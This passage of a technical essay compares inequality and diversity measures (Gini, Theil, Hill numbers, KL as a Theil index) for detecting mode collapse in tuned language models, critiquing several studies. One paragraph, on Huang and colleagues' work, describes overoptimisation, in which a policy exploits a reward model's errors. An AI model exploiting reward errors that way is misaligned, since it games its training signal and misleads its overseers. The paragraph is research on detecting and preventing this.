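| Simpson concentration | 0.347 | 0.340 |

The policy with two favourites is more concentrated than the other policy by the Gini coefficient but less concentrated by the Simpson measure. Its Lorenz curve is lower at the first two points, because its rare styles are rarer, and higher at the third, because its most common style is less dominant. The Gini coefficient depends on the whole area between the curve and the line of equality, and the shortfall at the first two points outweighs the excess at the third. The Simpson measure squares the shares, which gives more weight to the other policy's largest share, 0.52.

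Crossing Lorenz curves make such disagreements possible but don't guarantee them. Hariharan and colleagues give the distributions (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), neither of which majorises the other. The Gini coefficient, the Theil index and the Simpson concentration are all higher for the second distribution, and only the largest share is higher for the first.

The four-style table doesn't yet prove that the Gini coefficient adds anything to entropy, because the Theil index agrees with the Gini coefficient there. In the previous section's comparison of a lopsided policy with a truncated one, GE(2) agreed with the Gini coefficient but the Theil index did not. An analyst using effective numbers of orders 1 and 2 would have seen both disagreements without the Gini coefficient.

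The Gini coefficient can give a different ranking from every entropy when two policies' Lorenz curves cross twice. Suppose policy A has style shares of 0.46, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.04, and policy B has 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. Policy A is more concentrated by entropy, because its effective number of styles is smaller at every positive order (3.25 against 3.29 at order 1, and 2.96 against 2.99 at order 2). But it is less concentrated by the Gini coefficient, which is 0.315 for A and 0.325 for B.

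Three transfers turn the 0.45 policy into the 0.46 policy: 0.01 from the second style to the first, 0.04 from the second to the third, and 0.01 from the fourth to the third. The transfer of 0.04 makes the shares more equal, and the other two make them less equal. Each transfer is between neighbours in the ranking, so the Gini coefficient responds only to the amounts, and it falls because 0.04 is more than the other two combined. The other indices also respond to the gap between the two shares, which is much larger for the two small transfers.

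The Gini coefficient does contain information that no entropy contains, but in this case that information is a difference of 0.01 between two rather similar policies. Such a difference would seldom change a judgement about whether a policy had collapsed. When Lorenz curves cross, the curves themselves are more informative than another index. *Measuring inequality and social stratification with Lorenz curvature* (2026) takes this approach further by measuring how sharply the curve bends at each point.

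### Are the two measures complementary in practice?

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) sets out a protocol for asking a language model the same question many times and measuring how its brand recommendations vary. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which has a commercial product that uses the protocol. In one data set, three models answered each of five prompts about Valentine's gifts ten times. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt, the Gini coefficient and Shannon entropy had a rank correlation of −0.99. The preliminary version of the study had reported −0.72.

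The paper interprets this result in two incompatible ways. It calls the measures redundant for audits with a narrow range of prompts, but elsewhere cites the same −0.99 as confirmation that they are complementary, arguing that entropy responds most to the overall shape of a distribution, while the Gini coefficient responds most to dominance by a few brands.

The correlation of −0.99 supports treating the two measures as redundant. With 15 combinations and no ties, it means that one ranking is the reverse of the other except for roughly three swaps between neighbours, so one measure almost determines the order of the other. Żatuchin's own rule for the correlation table counts highly correlated pairs as redundant. The description of the Gini coefficient is also doubtful, because the coefficient gives no extra weight to transfers from the most common style. An index of order 2 or more is better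 suited to detecting dominance.

For style shares, though, the study is only weak evidence that inequality indices are redundant with entropy. The measures in the correlation table appear to use the number of brands in each answer. If so, they measure how evenly brand mentions are spread across the ten answers, not across brands. A model that named the same eight brands in all ten answers would then score zero inequality. Two of the three models also named almost no brands, and the program mostly counted word fragments in their answers. Of the 117 matches, 100 were "away" or "ember", and 89 were inside longer words. Ten of the 15 data points therefore contain very little information about brands.

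Even a clean correlation of −0.99 between an inequality index and entropy would not show that they are interchangeable. Two measures can rank very different policies almost identically and still differ on which of two similar policies is more concentrated. This matters when monitoring a training run, because successive versions of a policy may differ only slightly. A better test would compute both measures from the shares of the styles themselves and count how often they rank such pairs differently.

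### Evenness is not variety

An inequality index is zero for a policy that uses two styles evenly and for one that uses two hundred evenly, if each list contains only the styles in use. Listing unused styles raises the index. For example, adding three unused styles to the list of two raises the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.6. The effective number of styles stays at 2 when they are added, and it is 200 for the more varied policy.

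These differences follow from the ratio D/K. Splitting every style into two equally common variants doubles both D and K, so every index that depends only on their ratio stays the same, as the replication axiom requires. Hill numbers instead obey what ecologists call the replication principle, under which combining two collections of the same size, with the same pattern of shares and no types in common, doubles the diversity. Adding an unused style raises K but leaves D unchanged. Ramaciotti Morales and colleagues make it an axiom that diversity measures ignore unused types, so adding an empty "dictionaries" category to a bookcase doesn't change how diverse the books are. This axiom contradicts Hurley and Rickard's Babies criterion, which requires sparsity to rise when someone adds a zero.

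Both axioms are valid, but they concern different properties, which writers on diversity call variety (the number of types) and balance (how evenly the items divide among them). *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) reports a proof by Nijssen, Rousseau and Van Hecke that the Gini index is a perfect indicator of balance, and adds Rousseau's point that it does not measure variety. Mode collapse, as defined at the start, is a fall in variety in the ordinary sense of the word, which involves both properties.

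It would be convenient to divide diversity into two independent numbers, one for how many styles there are and one for how evenly the policy uses them. Jost (2010), in *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity*, shows that this is impossible, but that the number of types does split into independent diversity and inequality components. In the notation used here,

K = D × (K/D), or, at order 1, log K = H + T

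The asymmetry comes from the ranges these measures can take. The possible values of evenness depend on the number of styles: with two styles in use, D/K cannot fall below 0.5, while with two hundred it can fall to 0.005. But an effective number of 2 sets no upper limit on K/D, because the list of styles can be any length. *Quantifying evenness and linking it to diversity, beta diversity, and similarity* derives five classes of evenness measure, all functions of the same two quantities, a Hill number and the number of species.

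Whether an inequality index detects mode collapse can depend on which styles the analyst counts. Suppose tuning reduces a policy from two hundred equally common styles to two equally common ones. If the analyst counts only the styles that appear in each sample, every inequality index is zero both before and after tuning. If the analyst counts all two hundred styles each time, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.99 and the Theil index from 0 to 4.61.

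Dividing entropy by its maximum causes the same problem when the maximum changes. A policy with two equally common styles has a normalised entropy of 1. Suppose it gains a rare third style and the shares become 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Its entropy rises from 0.69 to 0.78 nats because the policy is slightly more varied, but its normalised entropy falls to 0.71 because the shares are much less even.

This can easily happen with text, where the number of distinct words depends on the settings. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, France and Albinsson (2026) asked models for impressions of five American cities and measured the entropy and Simpson concentration of the words. They also defined a normalised entropy that uses the number of distinct words in the sample. In their regression, that number grew by about 350 for each unit of sampling temperature, so normalised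 entropies at low and high temperatures would be relative to different maximums. Reporting the unnormalised entropy and the vocabulary size separately avoids this problem.

*Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies Hill numbers to AI-generated images of places. It explains them by comparing two forests. In the first, ten species are equally common, so the effective number of species is 10 at every order. The second is uneven, and its effective number falls to about 1.2 at order 2. Reporting several orders shows whether a low value comes from having few types or from one type being dominant.

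### Repetition within a prompt and across prompts

So far the shares have belonged to a single prompt. A real evaluation uses many prompts, and pooling all the replies before measuring can hide a collapse. Suppose an evaluation has equally many replies to each prompt. Let H(S) be the entropy of the pooled style shares and H(S | X) the average entropy within a prompt. The difference between them is the mutual information between prompt and style:

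I(X; S) = H(S) − H(S | X)

It measures how much knowing the prompt helps in predicting the style, and it is zero when the style shares are the same for every prompt. Subtracting both entropies from log K gives

pooled Theil = average within-prompt Theil − I(X; S)

The minus sign may be surprising, because the split by families of styles in the previous section added a between-group term. That calculation divided one list of styles into groups. This one averages several sets of shares over the same list, and averaging can only make shares more even or leave them as they were. Four policies, each with four styles and four prompts, show what the terms mean:

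| Behaviour of the policy | Within-prompt Theil | Mutual information | Pooled Theil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all four styles equally for every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives each prompt its own style | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Always uses one style for every prompt | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Uses the same two styles equally for every prompt | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

A pooled index has the same value for the policy that always gives each prompt its own style and the one that uses all four styles on every prompt, although a user who repeats a question would notice the difference. A within-prompt index has the same value whether each prompt has its own fixed style or all prompts share one template. Mutual information alone is not enough either, since it is zero for both the most varied policy in the table and the most repetitive one.

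In effective numbers, the subtraction becomes a multiplication, and the pooled effective number of styles is the within-prompt effective number times exp(I). *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) explains that ecologists use the same formula for forests sampled in several plots. There, exp(I) is the effective number of plots with no species in common. For the policy that gives each of four prompts its own style, the within-prompt effective number is 1 and exp(I) is 4, so the pooled effective number is 1 × 4 = 4.

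The Gini coefficient has no equally useful split. Its pooled value never exceeds the average within-prompt value, but the gap can be zero even when the prompts differ. If two styles have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 for one prompt and 0.6 and 0.4 for another, the Gini coefficients are 0.4 and 0.1. The pooled shares are 0.75 and 0.25, with a Gini coefficient of 0.25, which equals the average. The gap is zero because the same style is more common for both prompts, but the mutual information is 0.06 nats.

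Żatuchin's study reports two Gini coefficients for each model's brand recommendations, but the gap between them doesn't show how concentrated the answers to a single prompt are. For Gemini, OpenAI and Perplexity models, the coefficients of the pooled brand counts were 0.20, 0.31 and 0.27, while the "prompt-adjusted" coefficients were 0.69, 0.68 and 0.62. Żatuchin says the gap arises because pooling averages away the dominance of brands within individual prompts. However, the adjusted measure also pools, because it averages each brand's share over the prompts and then computes one Gini coefficient across brands. If every prompt produced the same number of recommendations, the two calculations would give identical results, so the gap must come from unequal numbers of recommendations or from some other difference in the calculation.

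### Template collapse in RAGEN-2

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, used the entropy version of this split to monitor training. They used reinforcement learning to train language models, mainly the small open model Qwen2.5-3B, as agents that write out some reasoning before acting. The tasks included a box-pushing puzzle, navigation on slippery ice and mathematics. "Template collapse" is their term for reasoning that still varies between attempts at the same input but hardly depends on what the input is. Entropy within each input stays high, while the mutual information between input and reasoning falls.

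Computing the mutual information exactly is impractical for long texts, so they estimated it by cross-scoring. They computed the probability of each piece of reasoning in a training batch under every prompt in that batch. If the reasoning depends on its prompt, that prompt should usually give it the highest probability. Under complete template collapse, this would happen only by chance, or 1.56 per cent of the time with 64 prompts. A second estimate compares the log probability under the true prompt with the log of the average probability across all prompts. Neither estimate needs a list of styles or an extra model.

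In training without intervention, estimated mutual information fell well before task success, while the entropy within each input remained high. Wang and colleagues then compared runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and prompt filtering rules. The best estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. Mutual information was clearly the better predictor, but its correlation was modest, and some of it may come from the filtering, which raised both mutual information and success. Wang and colleagues conclude that entropy is misleading in its direction, which is a strong conclusion to draw from correlations so close to zero.

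Their explanation concerns prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards. On these prompts, the reward provides little training signal, but the KL and entropy terms keep changing the policy in the same way for every input. To test this, they sorted prompts by reward variance and trained a separate policy on each quarter. Success and mutual information both declined steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. Filtering out low-variance prompts raised the average peak success rate on four tasks from 67.6 to 74.5 per cent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

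The rewards in these experiments came from tasks rather than human preferences, and Wang and colleagues did not compute an inequality index. The identity still shows how the Theil index would behave if someone sorted the reasoning into classes. The index would fail to detect template collapse if it were computed within each prompt, for the same reason that entropy did. A pooled index would rise as mutual information fell, provided that entropy within prompts stayed constant. But in the unfiltered runs, entropy within prompts rose sharply while mutual information fell, and those changes push the pooled index in opposite directions, so a monitor would have to report the within-prompt index and the mutual information separately.

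## Can the concentration of reward itself be measured?

The filter in RAGEN-2 ranked prompts by the variance of their rewards. A Gini coefficient computed on raw reward scores instead would mean very little, even though a prompt on which one response far outscores the rest resembles a country with one very rich person.

### Rewards have no natural zero

If three responses to a prompt have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the Gini coefficient of the rewards is 0.22. Adding 10 to each reward lowers it to 0.04. Both sets of rewards give the same choice probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences in reward, so preference data cannot show which set is right. The added constant doesn't affect tuning either, because it raises the expected reward of every policy by the same amount.

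The Gini coefficient can even rank two prompts in the wrong order. Rewards of 10, 14 and 18 for one prompt have a Gini coefficient of 0.13, lower than the 0.22 for rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for another. Yet raters would pick the best response over the middle one 98 per cent of the time for the first prompt and 73 per cent of the time for the second.

Negative scores, which are common in reward models, make the index unusable. Rewards of −0.9, 0.1 and 1.1 have a Gini coefficient of 4.4, though it normally stays below 1. For −1, 0 and 1, the coefficient is undefined because its formula divides by the mean, which is zero. The Theil index would require the logarithm of a negative number. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (Mages and Rohner, 2024) states the usual assumption that no value is negative and at least one is positive.

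The arbitrary constant matters in practice because real reward models score responses to some prompts much higher than responses to others. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored a set of human-rated responses with six released reward models. Differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 per cent of the variance in the reward scores, but for essentially none of the variance in the human ratings. A Gini coefficient computed for each prompt would partly reflect how high the model's scores for that prompt are overall.

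A prompt's reward level does carry some information about how good its responses are, though. On another data set, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled the responses to all prompts and kept the 30 per cent with the highest scores. When they subtracted each prompt's average score before selecting, the helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The level is still irrelevant to how reward is divided among a prompt's responses.

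Training a reward model on ratings instead of comparisons fixes the constant, since the model has to reproduce the ratings. But the scale's zero point is still a convention. If the raters had used a scale from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, ratings of 1, 2 and 3 would have become 2, 3 and 4, and their Gini coefficient would have dropped from 0.22 to 0.15.

### Measures that ignore the constant

One remedy is to measure gaps without dividing by the mean. Variance does this, and so does the Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute gap between two independent draws:

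D = ½ E|X₁ − X₂|

The Gini coefficient is the Gini deviation divided by the mean. The sets 1, 2, 3 and 11, 12, 13 both have a Gini deviation of 0.44 and a variance of 0.67.

*An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the Gini deviation to train reinforcement learning agents that avoid risk. The objective was the expected return minus a penalty on the spread of returns. If the variance measures that spread, multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 but the penalty by 100, so a change of units can change which policy is best. The Gini deviation avoids this problem because it grows in proportion to the rewards.

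Economists have a third option in Kolm's index, named after the same Serge-Christophe Kolm who anticipated some of Atkinson's ideas. It stays the same when everyone's income rises by an equal amount:

K = (1/κ) log[(1/n) Σ exp(κ(μ − xᵢ))]

The positive number κ sets how heavily the index weights the poorest. For reward, the highest values matter more, so it makes sense to reverse the sign of the exponent by using xᵢ − μ.

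The Gini deviation, the variance and Kolm's index all change with the unit of reward, and none has a fixed maximum. When every reward doubles, the Gini deviation doubles, the variance quadruples, and Kolm's index more than doubles unless κ is also halved. This dependence is tolerable in RLHF because the tuned policy depends on the rewards only through r/β, so rewards can be measured in units of β.

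A more serious weakness of variance and the Gini deviation is that they measure spread, not concentration. If ten responses are equally likely under the reference policy, both measures equal 0.09 whether one response earns 1 and nine earn 0, or nine earn 1 and one earns 0. But with β at 0.1, the tuned policy gives the one good response more than 99.9 per cent of the time in the first case, and spreads itself almost evenly over the nine good responses in the second. Kolm's index with the sign reversed and κ = 1/β is 0.67 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

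### The probability ratio as an income

A better quantity to divide is the ratio of tuned to reference probability:

w(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

We can treat the ratio w = π/π_ref as the income of each response drawn from the reference policy. A response that tuning has made three times as likely has an income of 3. Incomes are never negative, and an income of 0 means that the tuned policy never gives that response. The average income, weighted by reference probability, is always Σ π_ref · (π/π_ref) = Σ π = 1, as long as the tuned policy gives only responses that are possible under the reference.

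With a mean of 1, the Theil index of these incomes is the reference average of w log w:

T = Σ π_ref · (π/π_ref) log(π/π_ref) = Σ π log(π/π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is exactly the divergence that RLHF penalises. The generalised entropy index of order 2 is

GE(2) = ½ [Σ π_ref · (π/π_ref)² − 1] = ½ Σ (π − π_ref)²/π_ref

The last sum is the chi-squared divergence, another standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Some definitions, such as the one in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), include the factor of one half, which makes the divergence equal to the index. The mean log deviation is the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Mages and Rohner prove more generally that every generalised entropy index is an f-divergence, a family that includes both KL and chi-squared.

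In the running example, suppose that tuning changes the probability of every reply with a given opening by the same factor:

| Opening of the reply | Reference share | Tuned share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.67 |
| A direct recommendation | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| A question back | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A list of options | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| A short anecdote | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

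The Theil index of the ratio is 0.54, the same as the KL divergence given for this example at the start. GE(2) is 0.60 and the Gini coefficient is 0.52.

The ratio w also gives a measure of reward concentration. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, w is proportional to exp(r/β), so one can sample responses from the reference policy, score them, and compute an inequality index of exp(r/β) before any training. Adding a constant to the rewards multiplies every value of exp(r/β) by the same factor, which leaves a scale-independent index unchanged. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 therefore give the same Gini coefficient as rewards of 11, 12 and 13, which is 0.38 when β is 1 and 0.57 when β is 0.5. In the example with ten responses, the Theil index is 2.30 for the single winner and 0.11 for the single loser. Kolm's index, with the sign of the rewards reversed and κ = 1/β, equals β times the mean log deviation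 of w.

The concentration of reward can be measured, but only for a given reference policy and value of β. Recipes that drop the KL penalty have no β, so the ratio between the trained and reference policies must be calculated from their actual probabilities after training.

### Effective sample size

Statisticians already measure the inequality of such ratios, for a different reason. In importance sampling, they draw from one distribution, weight each draw by a probability ratio and so estimate averages under another. If a few draws carry most of the weight, the estimate is unreliable. The effective sample size is roughly the number of direct draws that would be equally informative. The usual formula, as a fraction of the n draws, is

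(Σw)² / (n Σw²) ≈ 1/(1 + 2 · GE(2))

because the average of w is 1 and the average of w² is 1 + 2 · GE(2). In the advice example the fraction is 0.46, so 1,000 replies from the reference policy are worth about 455 from the tuned one.

*Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) shows that the common formulas for effective sample size are Hill numbers, with draws in place of species. It also discusses a version based on the Gini coefficient, in which the effective fraction is 1 − G, or 0.48 here. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) had already included the Gini coefficient.

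These formulas can miss a collapsed policy. Martino and Elvira warn that the weights can look equal when every draw has landed in a remote tail of the target distribution. Suppose a tuned policy gives one response 99 per cent of the time, and the reference gives it one time in a million. A thousand reference draws will almost certainly miss it. If tuning has scaled down all the other responses equally, every draw has a ratio of about 0.01, so the Gini coefficient is zero and the effective fraction is 100 per cent, although the policy has collapsed. The average ratio is then 0.01 instead of 1, which reveals the error only if the analyst checks it before rescaling the weights.

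### What the KL penalty penalises

Since KL is a Theil index, RLHF already penalizes inequality, but only relative to the reference policy, which makes the penalty a poor measure of variety. If the reference policy uses two styles with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, a tuned policy that keeps those shares incurs no penalty. Evening the shares out to 0.5 each incurs a penalty of 0.51 nats, although it makes the policy more varied.

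The penalty also applies to individual responses, whereas collapse concerns styles. Theil's decomposition separates the two:

KL over responses = KL over style shares + Σ π(s) · KL within style s

Here π(s) is the tuned share of style s. A large divergence can come entirely from wording changes within styles whose shares have not moved. The KL reported for a training run is thus an upper limit on how far the style shares have moved.

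The choice of index affects how heavily the objective penalises extreme concentration. If a tuned policy always gives one response that had a reference probability of one in a thousand, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.69 points of reward. If the reference probability were one in a million, the divergence would only double, but GE(2) would rise from about 500 to about 500,000.

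Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak for much the same reason. Their concern is overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors on responses that the reward model's training data hardly cover. Their coverage coefficient, the average ratio π/π_ref under the tuned policy, equals 1 + 2 · GE(2), the reciprocal of the effective sample fraction. They add a chi-squared penalty to DPO with a one-line change, and prove that the modified method needs more data to match a policy with a higher coefficient. In economic terms, they moved from the Theil index towards one that gives more weight to the richest. Their theorem concerns the quality of the policy, and a policy that avoids rare responses could still settle on one common style.

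### Which style has gained?

Suppose two styles have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and training reverses them. The Gini coefficient doesn't register the change. It is 0.30 before and after, as the symmetry axiom requires. *The Divergence Index* describes the same problem with students. If a university is 75 per cent women and its engineering course is 75 per cent men, a diversity index has the same value for both.

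The KL divergence from the reference does detect the swap, with a value of 0.83 nats, but it is symmetric among responses with equal reference probabilities. If a reference policy uses two styles equally, changing their probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 gives the same divergence as changing them to 0.1 and 0.9, whichever style the reward favours.

The concentration index solves this by ranking the holders by a second quantity. Nanak Kakwani used it to study taxes, and Adam Wagstaff and colleagues brought it into health economics, where researchers rank people by income and ask whether illness falls mainly on the poor. For a policy, one can rank K styles from the lowest reward (1) to the highest (K) and compute

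C = (2/K) Σ i · pᵢ − (K + 1)/K

where pᵢ is the share of the style with rank i. If the second style in the example earns the higher reward, C moves from −0.30 to 0.30.

The index lies between −G and G, and it equals G when ranking the styles by how often the policy uses them gives the same order as ranking them by reward. In the advice example, if recommendations earned the highest reward and sympathy the second highest, with the other openings in their usual order, C would be 0.37 after tuning, compared with a Gini coefficient of 0.65. The gap would show that the policy had concentrated on a style other than the best-rewarded one.

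Adding a constant to the rewards or rescaling them does not change C, because C uses only their ranking. But this also means that a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10, so small errors in a reward model can reorder styles that are nearly tied. A value of zero is also ambiguous, because with three styles, C is zero both when the policy uses them equally and when it always uses the middle-ranked one. C should be reported alongside the Gini coefficient.

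The same index can test whether training followed the reward. The test would rank reference samples by reward and treat the ratio w as their income. At the exact optimum, w rises with reward, so C equals the Gini coefficient of w. If C is lower than that, the policy has departed from the optimum. No published study appears to have tried this on a language model.

### Success divided among problems

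Some recent papers apply the Gini coefficient and the Lorenz curve to reasoning models, but they measure concentration across units other than styles. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) measures how unevenly the disagreement between a base model and a reasoning model is spread across the tokens of a response. A high Gini coefficient means that the two models differ mainly at a few tokens.

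*Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2026) examines success across mathematics problems. Let F be the probability that a policy fails on a randomly chosen problem. Ordinary training lowers the average of F. The paper's method, multi-moment policy optimisation, lowers the sum of the averages of F, F², F³ and so on up to a chosen power, which was 4 in the main experiments. This is equivalent to lowering the expected number of attempts needed to reach the first success, with the count capped at five.

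The higher powers make the objective sensitive to inequality. A policy that always solves half its problems and never solves the rest has a sum of 2.0, while one that solves every problem half the time has the same average failure rate but a sum of 0.94. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if one list of failure rates majorises another and is not just a reordering of it, the first list has the higher sum, so the objective obeys the transfer principle.

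They trained two small Qwen3 models and compared the method with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The larger model averaged 47.6 per cent accuracy across five benchmarks with the new method and 45.0 per cent with GRPO. They then sampled 16 responses to each problem, excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for both policies, and computed the Gini coefficient of the success rates. The coefficient was lower for the new method at every cut-off they tried.

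Part of that difference may reflect higher accuracy. If success rates on two problems rise from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.8, the gap between them is unchanged, but their Gini coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.17. The Gini coefficient of the failure rates rises from 0.17 to 0.25. Zhang and colleagues divided each policy's success rates by their mean to remove differences in accuracy, but the Gini coefficient already divides by the mean, so this step doesn't change it. The Gini deviation would have been a safer choice, since it is 0.1 in all four cases.

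The new method also solved more problems at least once in 16 attempts (66.2 per cent against 62.2), which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence of broader exploration. But a policy that always took the same approach to a given problem could produce the same gain if that approach worked more often on the hard problems. Neither result shows whether the correct solutions to the same problem differ from one another.

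## How should responses be sorted into styles?

The advice replies in the running example had five predefined openings, but real responses are free text, so an analyst has to choose the list of styles before computing any index. That requires deciding which differences count, since two correct solutions to a mathematics problem may use different methods or only different words.

### Five ways of sorting

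| Method | Works best for | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Names, numbers and other short answers | Almost none | Separates two spellings of one answer |
| Executable verifier | Code and puzzles that a program can test | Writing a program for each kind of task | Merges different methods that give the same result |
| Hand-made labels | Features that people recognise, such as tone | Annotators' time for every response | Annotators disagree or lack the expertise |
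| Clustering of embeddings | Large collections of free text | Modest computing time | Groups by the wrong feature, or into too many groups |
| Model judge | Free text with a clear criterion | At least one model call per prompt | Misapplies the criterion on borderline cases |

Exact match suits questions like "name a country". *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* describes earlier work that put this question to chatbots in many separate sessions and computed Hill numbers from the answers. But even short answers can need cleaning before they are compared. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to name a grey filly, and it suggested both "Silver Mist" and "Silvermist", which exact match would count as two names.

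A verifier can run two pieces of code on the same inputs and put them in the same class if their outputs agree. It applies this rule consistently, but a verifier that only checks correctness sorts answers into just two classes, right and wrong, so it can't measure variety among correct answers.

People can label subtler features, but this takes more work. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) sorted responses by how certain they sounded. For each language, 15 people took a qualifying test, and the six most accurate labelled the full set. They reached no consensus on about 5 per cent of responses. Individual annotators matched the group's label 79 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the language, while automatic classifiers averaged 78 per cent. A lack of expertise can limit human labelling more than the effort involved. For *Task-Dependent Evaluation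 of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), 22 professional annotators judged whether pairs of responses differed in a useful way. The study excluded the mathematical problems because several annotators could not follow the solutions.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) report how well various measures distinguish diverse sets of human-written responses from less diverse ones. A measure based on sentence embeddings had an accuracy of 0.897 on one part of the benchmark, compared with 0.846 for their own method. But telling a varied set from a repetitive one is easier than putting every response in the right class. In some parts of the benchmark, each repetitive set consists of five paraphrases of one text.

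Clustering also requires choosing an encoder and, with the popular k-means method, the number of clusters. K-means set to ten clusters will produce ten even if all the responses are paraphrases of one another. The choice of encoder can also change the results. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) compared generated text with human text using several embedding-based measures. With one encoder, the measures gave nearly identical rankings, but changing the encoder moved one generator from second place to ninth.

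### Judges and their criteria

A judge needs a criterion for deciding whether two responses differ. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues count two responses as different only if someone who has read one would probably benefit from reading the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs by this rule, trained a small language model on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The main text gives the model's accuracy as 79 per cent, but an appendix gives 71 per cent. Measures of word overlap and two OpenAI models fine-tuned for the task did worse.

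The program turns pairwise judgements into classes by comparing each new response with a random member of every existing class. The response joins the first class that matches, or starts a new one if none does. Errors can build up in this procedure. If 21 per cent of comparisons went wrong, independently and equally often in both directions, ten equivalent responses would produce 2.1 classes on average, and ten completely different ones would produce only 5.4. The real errors must be less damaging, because the published averages extend beyond both figures, from 1.76 classes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.74 for Llama-3.2-1B. The classifier is probably more reliable on clear cases than on borderline ones.

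Khoriaty and colleagues raise another concern about using these classes to validate new diversity measures. The classes treated as ground truth come from a trained classifier, so a high correlation may only show that two models agree.

*MemBubble* (2026) gives a language model the same criterion and has it group all the responses to a prompt at once. This avoids a chain of pairwise comparisons, but the criterion still deliberately ignores tone and length. In the running example, replies that open with sympathy might give quite different advice. A judge following this criterion would put them in different classes, and the collapse in openings would not show up in the measurement. An analyst who wants to measure that collapse needs a criterion that mentions openings.

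### When one style becomes two

A sorting method can split one style into several near-duplicates, and no inequality index is immune to this. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) proves this for wealth on digital platforms such as Bitcoin. One person there can hold money under several false identities, known as Sybils, so there can be more accounts than people.

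Splitting one person's money between accounts can make wealth look less equal. Suppose two people have 10 each, and the second divides the money into accounts of 9 and 1. If we count each account separately, the list changes from (10, 10) to (10, 9, 1), and the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.30, although neither person has become richer or poorer.

Yaish and colleagues call a measure Sybil-proof if splitting one person's holdings across several accounts never changes its value. They prove that no Sybil-proof measure satisfies the transfer principle. For example, a person who owns everything could appear as two accounts with 0.5 each, or as two accounts with 0.9 and 0.1. A Sybil-proof measure must give both lists the same value because they come from the same owner, but the transfer principle requires a higher value for the second list.

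Even a measure that only has to be zero for equal distributions and positive for all others cannot be Sybil-proof. The Sybil-proof measures are those that depend only on total wealth. Style shares always add up to 1, so such a measure would give every policy the same value.

Yaish and colleagues study wealth, not text, so applying their theorem to styles is an inference. The mathematics carries over because the proof uses only lists of non-negative numbers. But people may deliberately split their wealth in any way they like, while a clustering program makes particular kinds of mistake. So although the theorem rules out complete immunity, an index could still be fairly stable under a given program's mistakes.

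Those mistakes can be large enough to reverse a verdict. Suppose a clustering divides the sympathetic openings into ten equally common variants, such as "I'm sorry to hear that" and "That sounds hard", and leaves the other four styles alone. It treats the replies before and after tuning in the same way:

| Classes counted | Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | Gini | 0.20 | 0.65 |
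| Original five | Effective number, order 1 | 4.69 | 2.10 |
| Fourteen, with sympathy split | Gini | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Fourteen, with sympathy split | Effective number, order 1 | 9.35 | 13.25 |

With fourteen classes, the policy appears more varied after tuning on both measures. This kind of mistake is plausible because k-means tends to place more clusters where there are more responses, which in a collapsed policy is inside the dominant style.

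Inequality indices and effective numbers can also support opposite conclusions when a holder is split. When (10, 10) becomes (10, 9, 1), the Gini coefficient rises, which suggests more concentration, while the effective number of holders rises from 2 to 2.35, which suggests more variety.

### Giving partial credit for differences

Ecologists face the same problem when a biologist reclassifies one species as two. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, solve it by adding information about how similar the species are. For styles, let Zᵢⱼ be the similarity between styles i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The diversity of order q is

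D = (Σ pᵢ · (Zp)ᵢ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q)), where (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

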